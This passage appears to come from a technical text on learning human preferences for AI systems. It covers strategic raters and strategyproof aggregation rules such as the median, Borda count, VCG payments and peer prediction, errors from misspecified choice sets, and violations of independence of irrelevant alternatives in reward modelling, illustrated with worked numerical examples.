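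A dictatorship fails if the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite and the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice. The winning reply is then worth about 1 in total, while the dictator's second choice would have been worth almost k. A rule with only two possible outcomes fails when all the raters want other replies. Choosing a dictator at random fails when every rater has a different favourite but the same second choice, because the rule never picks that second choice, which would nearly satisfy everyone.

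The proof works only if raters could hold any ranking of the options. Single-peaked preferences rule out many rankings, including any that put 50 below both 40 and 70. This is why the median can be strategyproof without being a dictatorship.

### A median for many features

To extend the median to replies with many features, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best behaviour for any set of weights is then to turn features with positive weights up as far as possible and features with negative weights down as far as possible, so each rater is voting for more or less of each feature. A rater whose weight has the same sign as the median already has what they want on that feature, and a rater whose weight has the opposite sign can't change that sign by exaggerating.

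Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately by maximum likelihood, with a range of plausible values around each estimate.
2. Compute the median of each weight across raters, for every combination of plausible values.
3. Judge each possible behaviour by the medians that make it look worst, and choose the behaviour with the highest value on this test.

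If the system knew the reported weights exactly, lying would never pay. With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so the guarantee is approximate. Ignoring logarithmic terms,

largest gain from lying ∝ κ · √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours poorly. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit.

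Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the value the method loses when raters are honest. One part of the bound is proportional to k√(d/n), so it grows with the number of raters. To double the number of raters without raising this part, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

The other part, proportional to √(d/k), is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the mean. It relies on the claim that the median of the raters' weights approaches the mean as the developer adds raters, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so jokes would raise total value, but the median stays at −1 however many raters take part, and the method removes the jokes. The method resists exaggeration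 because it ignores how strongly raters feel, even when they report their feelings truthfully.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Ordinary reward-model training pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score to each reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that this ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up its share of wins against every other option. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that this happens even when developers don't intend to favour any voting rule.

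The result follows from how training fits the Bradley-Terry model. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy one condition for each reply:

sum of predicted win shares = sum of actual win shares

A reply's predicted wins increase with its score, so the reply with more actual wins gets the higher score.

This gives raters a reason to lie about a strong rival to their favorite reply. Suppose three raters rank replies X, Y and Z in that order, and two others rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows the sum of each reply's win shares when all five are honest, and when two of X's supporters claim to prefer Z to Y.

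| Reply | All honest | Two raters lie about Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Y | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Z | 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

When all five raters answer honestly, Y scores highest, although three of them prefer X. The two lies make X score highest instead. Neither lie is about X, so a developer who checks only the comparisons involving the winning reply would find no false answers.

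### Counting votes on each question

The same training can avoid this incentive if the system uses the scores differently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) models a system that chooses between two replies at a time, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and never searches for the best of many. If training and use involve the same mix of questions, the trained system has the same average effect as a lottery that picks a random rater for each question and copies that rater's choice. Lying about Y and Z then only makes the system choose badly between Y and Z.

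Raters whose choices are noisy can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose three raters choose X over Y 68%, 30% and 30% of the time. The lottery picks X about 43% of the time, but if the first rater starts choosing X every time, this rises to 53%. Raters who already choose their preferred option every time can't exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard training becomes strategyproof in the limit where all raters choose this way.

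They also propose rules that remove the incentive to exaggerate. A system could estimate each rater's preferences, convert them into a vote on each question, and decide the outcome by any rule in which an extra vote never hurts an option. Claiming a stronger preference would not change a rater's vote.

These rules can go badly wrong when a few people care a great deal and most others lean slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that copying a random rater can then achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total value. In the four datasets they examined, the rule lost only a limited fraction of that value. The datasets covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, the last with choices by 2,387 people. They treated the recorded choices as honest, so their results estimate how much value the rule loses but not how much lying it would prevent.

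### Making exaggeration expensive

Payments can let raters report how strongly they feel without rewarding exaggeration. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose the choice is between caution settings of 50 and 70. Two raters prefer 50, one by $20 and the other by $15, and a third prefers 70 by $30. The setting is 50, because the first two raters' combined $35 exceeds $30. If the third rater claims $40 instead, the setting becomes 70, but this rater pays the $35 that the others lose for a change worth only $30 to the third rater, and so loses $5 by lying.

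In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to people who can compare options but can't put a price on them. They apply it to a local electricity market, where households shift their heating or laundry to help the grid. The system asks each household a set of informative comparisons, estimates its costs with the Bradley-Terry model, and computes VCG payments from the estimates. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons it answers.

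The guarantee depends on the system using the correct value of each household's rationality parameter, beta, which measures how reliably the household chooses. If a household's true beta is twice the value the system uses, its costs appear twice as large as they are and the payments are wrong. Asking about options that come with different payments might partly fix this, because the value of the payments in money is known.

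Other researchers have designed VCG-style payments for training language models, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. A chatbot company using VCG-style payments would have to charge users whenever their feedback changed the outcome at other people's expense.

### Paying raters according to other raters' answers

A developer can also use payments to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report on the same item.

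Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are good, and raters get a good impression from 80% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. The chance that a second rater has a good impression is then 68% if the first rater had one and 32% if not. The system converts the first rater's report into the matching forecast, 68% or 32%, and pays that rater 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. A rater with a good impression earns 0.78 on average by reporting it and 0.65 by lying.

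However, if all the raters agree to report "good" every time, each earns 0.90 without reading anything. Honest reporting is a rater's best strategy only when the others are honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

The developer in this example also has to know how impressions relate to quality. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes this requirement by asking raters for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than raters predicted. If 40% of raters prefer reply X to reply Y and the average prediction was 30%, answering "X" earns ln(40/30), or 0.29 points. Answering "Y" earns ln(60/70), or −0.15. Raters earn further points for accurate predictions.

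The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who prefers X therefore expects more people to choose X than someone who prefers Y would, and so expects X to be more popular than the average prediction. As with peer prediction, this reasoning works only if the other raters are honest.

Under both methods, a rater's other goals can outweigh the incentive to tell the truth. In the peer prediction example, a lie costs the rater 0.13 of the largest possible payment, so a rater who would give up more than that to change the chatbot's behaviour will still lie.

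### Giving accurate raters more influence

When the truth eventually comes out, a system can reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan consider a navigation service whose users report how likely it is that a road is congested. Road sensors later reveal the answer, and the system updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight · (1 − α · squared error)

where α sets the size of the penalty. All the weights fall over time, but those of accurate raters fall more slowly.

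A rule that seems sensible can encourage lying. Hao and Duan describe one that gives a rater a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for a larger error. A rater who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion expects a weight of 0.3 for honestly reporting 60% and 0.6 for claiming 80%. Under the squared-error rule, the honest report has an expected error of 0.24 and the exaggerated one 0.28, so the rater keeps more influence by being honest.

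They prove that three common alternatives have flaws. Methods that infer the truth from agreement among raters reward them for siding with the majority. Hedge, an online-learning method with an exponential penalty, encourages confident raters to exaggerate. The median keeps raters honest but never gives the most accurate rater full influence.

With N raters and T rounds, the method's average squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most

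3 · √(ln N / (2T))

With ten raters, this limit is 0.32 after 100 rounds. That guarantees very little, because guessing 50% every time gives an error of only 0.25. After 10,000 rounds, the limit is 0.03. In experiments, the probability of choosing the most accurate rater rose from 1/N to over 0.9.

The proof of truthfulness assumes that raters want influence for its own sake. A resident who wants less traffic on their street may report a jam that isn't there and willingly lose some influence. The method also needs a fact to check answers against, and no sensor can show whether a user really prefers one reply to another.

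### Checking unpaid users

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, who have no contract and little reason to take care. A company can't easily test them with questions that have known answers, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. The probability that a user picks the stronger model's reply is

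1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.2 does so 55% of the time. The method estimates each user's η from their past choices and discards data from the least attentive.

Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the attentive answers. They trained a language model on the users' choices and measured how often it beat its original version. Discarding the least attentive fifth of users raised the win rate by one to six percentage points in all four main tests. When both replies came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users were equally likely to pick either reply.

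The method is designed to detect carelessness, but strategic users may be very careful. If the stronger model writes longer replies, a user who marks down every long reply to make the chatbot brief will look inattentive, but so will an honest user who prefers short replies. A more patient strategic user could get a high attentiveness score by answering most comparisons honestly, and lie only on the subject they want to influence.

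### Whether raters have enough to gain

One objection to all these schemes is that a single rater among thousands has little influence and little motive to lie. In an average of 1,000 ratings, changing a report from 70 to 100 moves the average by 0.03 points. The emoji example is consistent with this objection because it has only ten honest raters. A thousand honest raters could offset the dishonest rater's claim if each cared a thousandth as much as that rater claims to.

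The objection is weaker when few people rate a given subject. A reward model often learns from only one comparison per reply, so a handful of raters may provide most of the evidence about a narrow topic. A recommender that learns one person's tastes has a single rater, who controls all the data and receives the resulting recommendations. Raters can also act together. If 50 out of 1,000 raise their reports from 70 to 100, the average rises by 1.5 points.

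Evidence from recommenders suggests that people do use this control. In 2024, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues reported an experiment with a music player they had built. Participants told that its algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons nearly twice as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms to shape future recommendations. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it. A system that treats this as a low valuation will get their tastes wrong.

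On review sites, businesses have the most to gain from false reviews. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could. Hotels with an independent competitor nearby had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor. We would expect this if some owners were posting false reviews of their rivals, although we can't tell from the comparison which reviews were false.

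Hao and Duan cite findings that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, falsely claim certain demographics, experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. These workers lie to earn more money, which is different from lying to steer a chatbot, and most probably don't care how the chatbot later behaves. Annotators with a stake in its answers, such as campaigners who rate replies about their own cause, would have a stronger motive to steer it.

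## Choices from a limited set of options

An honest rater with settled preferences can still mislead a system that has no record of the other options. A choice is evidence only about how the chosen option compares with the rejected ones. Suppose a system has the correct values for answers B (60) and C (40), but gives answer A equal chances of being worth 70 or 50. If the rater picks B over A, the probability that A is better than B falls from 50% to 32% under the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 0.076. If the rater picks B over C, the probability stays at 50%, because A's value doesn't affect how often the rater picks B over C.

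The set of options is easy to get wrong. A film service may have thousands of films in its catalogue and show forty on a viewer's home page. The viewer may notice only six of the forty, and two of those may be in a language the viewer doesn't understand. The choice set then contains four films, and pressing play on one of them provides no evidence about the rest of the catalogue. Ability matters even more when people teach by demonstration, because they can only demonstrate what they are able to do.

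*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why choice sets are often unknown. Sometimes nobody recorded them. Data on where students enrol, for example, may leave out which colleges admitted them. In other cases the set exists only in the person's mind, as when a shopper buys a computer without knowing about most of the models for sale. A choice shows only that someone preferred an option to the others they considered, so it shows nothing about their preferences if they considered just one.

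### The unseen peanuts

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

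Some invented values show how fast this error grows. Suppose the flashy pack is worth 1 to the shopper and buying nothing is worth 0. The plain pack is worth 3 if the shopper wants value for money and 0 if not. The system initially gives each possibility a probability of 0.50, and beta is 1. If the shopper saw both packs, then

P(flashy, if the shopper wants value) = e¹ / (e¹ + e³ + e⁰) = 0.11

P(flashy, if not) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.58

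By Bayes' rule, a system that makes this assumption lowers its probability that the shopper wants value to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.58), or about 0.17. After five such purchases, the probability is 0.0003. But if the shopper never saw the plain pack, the probability of buying the flashy one is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73, whatever the shopper wants, so the system's probability should stay at 0.50 however many times the shopper buys it.

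A single purchase changes what the system does. At a probability of 0.50, the plain pack has an expected value of 1.5, so a system shopping for this person would buy it. At 0.17, its expected value falls to 0.5, so the system would buy the flashy pack instead. If the shopper does want value, they lose 2 points on every trip.

The system could instead be uncertain whether the shopper noticed the plain pack. If it assigns a 50% chance to this, one purchase lowers the probability to 0.39 rather than 0.17. After five purchases, the probability is 0.10 if the system assumes a fresh 50% chance of noticing on every trip. If it assumes that a shopper who misses the pack once will keep missing it, the probability is 0.43, because five flashy purchases in a row are mainly evidence that the shopper never saw the plain pack.

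### Which errors do the most harm

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the set that a system assumes compares with the person's actual set, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. If the shopper wants value, the peanut error belongs to class B2, because the assumed set is larger and the shopper never saw the best pack. Their classification leaves out cases in which the person picks something outside the assumed set, since the system could then detect its mistake and fall back on safe behaviour.

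Freedman and colleagues tested each class in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids, where some squares contain lava. A robot starts in one corner and can earn a reward by reaching the opposite corner. A simulated person demonstrates the best path in their choice set, and the robot infers from that path how much the person minds lava and long routes. The researchers drew the actual and assumed choice sets at random, with 24 cases per class. They measured regret as the value the robot lost by using the wrong set instead of the correct one, so a negative figure means the error happened to help.

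| Class | Assumed set compared with actual set | Best option available to the person | Mean regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.228 | Too low |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every class, because most errors didn't shift the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. The high average for B3 comes from a few extreme cases. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the average.

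Such extremes occur because the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. Suppose a page offers answers C, worth 40, and D, worth 20, and the rater picks C. If the system's log wrongly lists the options as C and two better answers, A and B, the rater appears to have chosen the worst of the three, and the system learns the opposite of what the rater wants. This can't happen in class B2 if the person had a real choice, because the assumed set then contains the inferior options that the person rejected.

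Freedman and colleagues also prove that these errors can cancel out on average. Their theorem requires that the person pick the same option from either set, and that each error be as likely as the reverse error, in which the actual and assumed sets are swapped. Swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero.

These conditions exclude many cases that matter in practice. A shopper who wants value would usually have bought the plain pack if they had seen it, so the theorem doesn't cover the peanut error. A developer who always assumes that people consider every option can't rely on the theorem either, because their errors all go in the same direction.

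In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues replaced the random choice sets with a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people often take the word "goal" to mean the end of a task. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Although the two sets differed only by that path, the regret was 0.666. The simulations are simple, and random choice sets are unrealistic, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, so the averages are weak evidence of how often serious errors occur outside the simulations.

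### Assuming that people can do less

Freedman and colleagues suggest that developers lean towards assuming a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for leaning towards a small one. They consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by steering it with a joystick. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't steer well enough to spill less than three quarters of the coffee.

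Suppose the robot considers only two explanations: the user wants to keep the coffee in the cup, or wants to spill it. Each quarter of a cup kept or spilled, whichever the user wants, is worth one point. Beta is 1, and the explanations start out equally likely. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to the true explanation.

| Spills the robot thinks the user could have shown | After one demonstration | After three |
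|---|---|---|
| None, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 75% or 100% | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 75% only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The robot with the largest set becomes nearly certain that the user likes spilling coffee, while the robot with the smallest learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that these are the worst cases for overestimating and underestimating a person's abilities, assuming that the person always picks the best option they have. They prefer to risk learning nothing, because an uncertain robot hasn't committed to the wrong goal.

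A robot can't wait for people to demonstrate everything they can do, because people choose demonstrations in order to teach. If a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and has a beta of 5 with values between 0 and 1, there is at most a 29% chance that they will turn it over at least once in 50 attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the demonstrations. They add small random disturbances to a path, and look for similar paths that need fewer joystick commands and others in which the commands change less. The robot then compares each demonstration only with these alternatives and the user's other demonstrations.

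In Jonnavittula and Losey's user study, ten students gave a robot arm three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks: dropping rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker, and carrying coffee. The method estimated the intended goal more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and produced better robot behaviour. It also did better than a method that used only random disturbances, and students rated it above both. However, the researchers had made every task impossible to demonstrate properly, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when people can demonstrate exactly what they want. A skilled user who tips a jug slightly to pour a little milk might find that the robot learns not to pour at all.

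The guarantee that underestimating the options at worst teaches the system nothing also depends on people choosing perfectly. Suppose the shopper could also buy a luxury pack, worth 3 to someone who doesn't want value and 0 to someone who does. If the shopper saw all three packs, buying the flashy one is equally likely under both explanations, so the probability stays at 0.50. A system that leaves out the luxury pack repeats the earlier calculation and gets 0.17, becoming confident without good reason even though its assumed set is too small. This may help explain why smaller sets usually made the robot too confident in the simulations by Freedman and colleagues.

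The two recommendations differ partly because they suit different users. In Freedman and colleagues' classification, assuming too few options always falls into class A1, which had a mean regret of 0.04. Assuming too many options gave a mean regret of −0.04 when the best option was available to the person and 0.228 when it wasn't. With 24 cases per class, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense. Assuming too few options is safer when people probably can't do what they want, as with a difficult joystick, while assuming a larger set is more reasonable for a skilled user with good controls.

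### Menus that the system makes itself

A recommender decides what its users can choose from, so it shapes the data it later learns from. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, ran an experiment that shows how large an error this can cause. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among ten goods from the campus bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection of the goods, usually two to seven. Prices varied, and a higher price made a good more likely to appear, much as a shop might put its most profitable products where customers will notice them. Each student then received the item they had picked in one randomly selected choice, plus the rest of the $25 in cash.

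Abaluck and Adams-Prassl fitted a standard choice model using the goods each student actually saw, and estimated that a price increase of about $4 halved the odds that a student would choose an item. When they instead assumed that students had chosen among all ten goods, the estimate rose to about $13. This understated the effect of price by more than two thirds, because students often bought expensive goods that they often saw, and in the model those purchases looked like indifference to price. The model also undervalued goods that seldom appeared. It placed one far below the reference product, although students who could choose between the two slightly preferred the rarer one.

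Position on a page can cause the same error. Suppose 90% of users notice the first answer in a list and 30% notice the fifth. Users who notice answer A click on it 50% of the time, and users who notice answer B click on it 40% of the time. If B is first and A is fifth, 36% of users click on B and 15% click on A. A developer who knows how often users notice each position can divide by those rates to recover the correct figures of 40% for B and 50% for A. But if the developer wrongly believes that half of users notice the fifth answer, the estimate for A is 30%, which puts it below B.

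#### How a recommender can confirm its own guess

The error can sustain itself if a system keeps offering what people chose before. Suppose a recommender can show only two of the three answers and shows the two with the most past choices. Users have already chosen B and C a few times each, but A is new and has not been chosen yet. After 1,000 more visits, users have chosen B about 820 times and C about 180 times. They have never chosen A, the best of the three, because the recommender has not shown it.

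If the system treats all three answers as available, it will count these visits as evidence against A. If, as before, it has the values of B and C and initially assigns equal probability to A being worth 70 or 50, each visit halves the odds that A is worth 70, whether the user picks B or C. After ten visits, the probability that A is worth 70 is 0.1%. Testing the recommender on its own records wouldn't reveal the problem, because they contain no visit in which someone chose A.

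### Two bad answers and no way to reject both

A menu can also mislead if it doesn't let the rater choose nothing. Without that option, a rater picks the better of two poor replies, worth 15 and 5, as often as they pick A over B, because the difference in value is the same. A system that treats chosen replies as good and rejected replies as bad would rate the reply worth 15 above B.

A "neither" option distinguishes these cases. If the rater values rejecting both replies at 50, the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 0.076 gives the following probabilities.

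| Replies offered | Better reply | Worse reply | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 70 and 60 | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| Worth 15 and 5 | 6% | 3% | 91% |

The developer has to keep the "neither" answers. Discarding them as missing data would leave both pairs with the same two-to-one ratio and hide that one pair was bad. Like anchor labels, these answers measure quality only relative to the rater's own standard.

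Forced choice does less harm if the developer only needs a ranking. The Yale students had to take one of the goods and couldn't keep the full $25. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl argue that this didn't bias their results, because it left each student's ranking of the goods unchanged.

### Recording and varying what people see

The simplest remedy for an unknown choice set is to record what the system offered, in what order, and what appeared on the screen. In the example with 1,000 visits, these records would show that users had never rejected A. The recommender's probability that A is better would correctly stay at 50%, but it would not change as long as the recommender showed only B and C.

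To learn about A, the system has to show it to someone. If it replaces C with A in a random 5% of visits, about 50 of the 1,000 visitors choose between A and B, and about 34 of them pick A. The chance that A wins a majority is over 99%. If the untested option turns out to be poor, though, some visitors will see a worse page. Choosing these visitors at random makes them comparable with everyone else. If the system showed A only to people who were predicted to like it, a high rate of clicks could reflect those people's tastes rather than A's general appeal.

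Randomly changing items' positions can also show how often people notice each place on the page. In the earlier list, A gets clicks from 45% of users when it is first and 15% when it is fifth, so users are three times as likely to notice the first item as the fifth. That ratio is enough to rank A and B correctly. This assumes that position affects only whether people notice an item. If they also treat first place as a sign of quality, the ratio combines both effects.

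Even a record of the page doesn't show which options the person considered. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl caution that search rank and eye-tracking data only correlate with consideration, and recommend using them to estimate the probability that someone considered an option.

### Inferring the hidden choice set

Economists have developed methods for data in which nobody recorded the choice sets. Many build on a two-stage model that Manski described in 1977, in which a person first considers some of the options and then picks one of them:

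P(choosing an option) = sum over possible sets of [ P(considering that set) × P(choosing the option from that set) ]

Both parts are unknown, and different combinations can predict the same choices. In the example of the two packs of peanuts, suppose one group of shoppers wants value but notices the plain pack on only 20% of trips, while another group has no interest in value but notices the plain pack on 80% of trips. Both groups buy the flashy pack about 61% of the time, the plain pack 17% and nothing 22%. Purchase rates alone therefore can't distinguish the groups, however many purchases are recorded.

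#### Repeated choices

Following the same people over time can help if their choice sets stay the same. Suppose each shopper either always or never notices the plain pack, and 20% of the shoppers who want value notice it, compared with 80% of the others. The overall shares are unchanged, but after three trips each, 12% of the shoppers who want value have bought the plain pack every time, compared with less than 1% of the others. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) proves that three or more choices from the same hidden set are enough to recover how choice sets and choices vary together. A recommender that changes its page on every visit would break the assumption that the set stays the same.

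#### Responses to price

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes instead. In standard models where people consider every option, raising the price of X by a dollar increases demand for Y as much as raising the price of Y by a dollar increases demand for X. This symmetry can fail if prices also affect which options people consider. For example, an insurance customer may look at rival plans only after their current plan becomes more expensive.

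For this example, the formula is

proportional change in the share who look around = (effect of the current plan's price on the rival's share − effect of the rival's price on the current plan's share) / rival's share

Suppose a rival plan has a 20% share. A $1 increase in the current plan's price raises this share by 3 percentage points, while a $1 increase in the rival's price raises the current plan's share by only 1 point. The 2-point difference is 10% of the rival's share, so the increase in the current plan's price raised the number of people who look around by about 10%. To find the total share who look around, and not just the change, the researcher needs a further assumption, such as that everyone would look around if the current plan became expensive enough.

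Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used the Yale data to test a related method, which allows for the possibility that people overlook individual goods. They applied it without the record of what each screen had shown. Two versions of the method estimated the effect of price at −0.196 and −0.157, compared with −0.173 when the researchers used the record and −0.054 when they assumed that students had seen everything. Estimates for rarely shown goods were much less precise. The researchers generated the screens by the kind of process that their method assumes, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when real attention works differently.

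Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the approach to prescription drug insurance in the American Medicare programme, where over 90% of people keep their existing plan. If everyone had considered every plan, moving people automatically to cheaper ones would have no effect, because they would switch back. Allowing for inattention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated large benefits from moving only those who would save at least $300, and negligible average benefits from moving everyone. An earlier version of the work, by Abaluck and Adams (2017), also covered hotel choices on Expedia.

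The method needs a feature like price that varies widely and affects both how much people value an option and whether they consider it. If flashy packaging makes shoppers overlook the plain peanuts at every price, demand stays symmetrical and the method can't detect the oversight. Chatbot replies have no obvious equivalent of price. The method also assumes that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to unobserved influences on taste. Molinari, in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), notes that one hidden trait, such as a shortage of cash, may affect both what people want and what they can consider. In supermarket scanner data, the work on repeated choices found such a link, which can bias estimates of how people respond to prices.

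#### Settling for a range

Barseghyan and colleagues assume nothing about how choice sets arise except that everyone considered at least some known number of options. If there are five options and a person considered at least three, the chosen option must be among that person's top three, because they can have overlooked at most two better ones. This rules out some preferences but usually leaves a range that could have produced the data. The minimum has to be at least two, since someone who considered only one option could have any preferences.

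They applied the method to 111,890 households choosing among five deductibles for car insurance. A deductible is the amount a household pays towards a claim before the insurer pays the rest. Moving from a $100 to a $200 deductible cut the price of insurance by the same amount as moving from $200 to $250, but could add twice as much to what the household paid on a claim. A household that found the first step worthwhile should also have taken the second. Yet 15.2% chose $200, more than the combined 14.8% who chose $100 or $250.

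Under the model, at least 76% of households must have considered fewer than five deductibles. The data were also compatible with much less risk aversion than several earlier models had implied, so a model that is wrong about which options people considered can overstate their risk aversion. Both results assume that households compare the options they consider by expected utility. A household that chose $200 because an agent suggested it, or because it seemed a sensible middle figure, would fit the data without having overlooked any deductible.

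The range also becomes less useful as choices become noisier. When Barseghyan and colleagues added random variation equal to half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk. Computing the range can also be slow. A simulation with 17 options and noisy choices took over 19 hours on one workstation, although a simpler problem with 101 options took less than 20 minutes. A recommender with thousands of items would probably need looser limits, which are faster to compute but rule out fewer possible preferences.

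## How people pick among the options they see

Even with an exact list of the options a rater considered, a system can misinterpret the choice if it assumes the wrong rule for how the rater picked one. Most systems use the Boltzmann rule. For menus of three or more options, this rule implies that adding an option reduces every other option's share of choices by the same proportion. People's choices often don't follow this pattern, sometimes for good reasons.

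### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Boltzmann rule divides every option's exponential by the same total, so the total cancels when we compare two options:

P(A) / P(B) = exp( beta · (v(A) − v(B)) )

Because this formula includes no third option, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). With a beta of 0.076, the odds of A over B are 2.14 to 1 both when the rater chooses between only A and B (68% against 32%) and when C is also available (63.7% against 29.8%).

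Pitis also derives the rule from the condition. Let the odds between two options be some function ψ of their difference in value. In a menu of three, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂)

If people are always more likely to choose better options, only an exponential function satisfies this equation, so a developer who accepts IIA in this form also accepts the Boltzmann rule.

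The Thurstone model violates the condition only slightly. With independent Gaussian noise, adding C raises the odds of A over B from 2.14 to 2.17, so the shape of the noise matters little here. Larger violations occur when the noise in different options is not independent, as with options that are nearly the same.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to the Boltzmann rule in 1960. His example used two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with buses. In their version, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The Boltzmann rule now gives each option a probability of one third, so adding the blue bus reduces driving from 50% to 33%. More plausibly, half the trips would still be by car and each bus would get a quarter.

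If the plausible shares are correct, a system that fits the Boltzmann rule to the three-way choices will score the car ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the red bus. It will then predict that the commuter drives 67% of the time once the blue bus is gone, but the true figure is 50%.

Pooled choices can violate IIA even when each person's choices fit it, as when half of all commuters always drive and the rest toss a coin between buses.

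In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that preferences over text always have this problem, because almost any message has others that mean the same thing. In one of their examples, 60% of people prefer one kind of reply and 40% prefer another. When people choose from two replies of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular replies split their supporters and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. Training on these choices scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. With one reply of each kind, training would score the popular kind higher by 0.41.

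The error grows as a chatbot improves, because its menus then contain more replies of the popular kind. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the share of people who must prefer that kind before it gets the higher score. If 80% of a chatbot's replies are of that kind, the share is 50% for pairs, 60% for menus of three and 66% for menus of four.

They tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also stood in for human annotators, with instructions that led it to favour the informative answers about 70% of the time. They trained one reward model on pairs with one answer from each system, and another on menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer from these menus about 70% of the time, although IIA implies 88%. Each GPT-4 answer was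 therefore chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. On new pairs, the model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, while the model trained on menus did worse than guessing. The experiment used one question and no human annotators, so it shows how such choices affect a reward model but not how often people make them.

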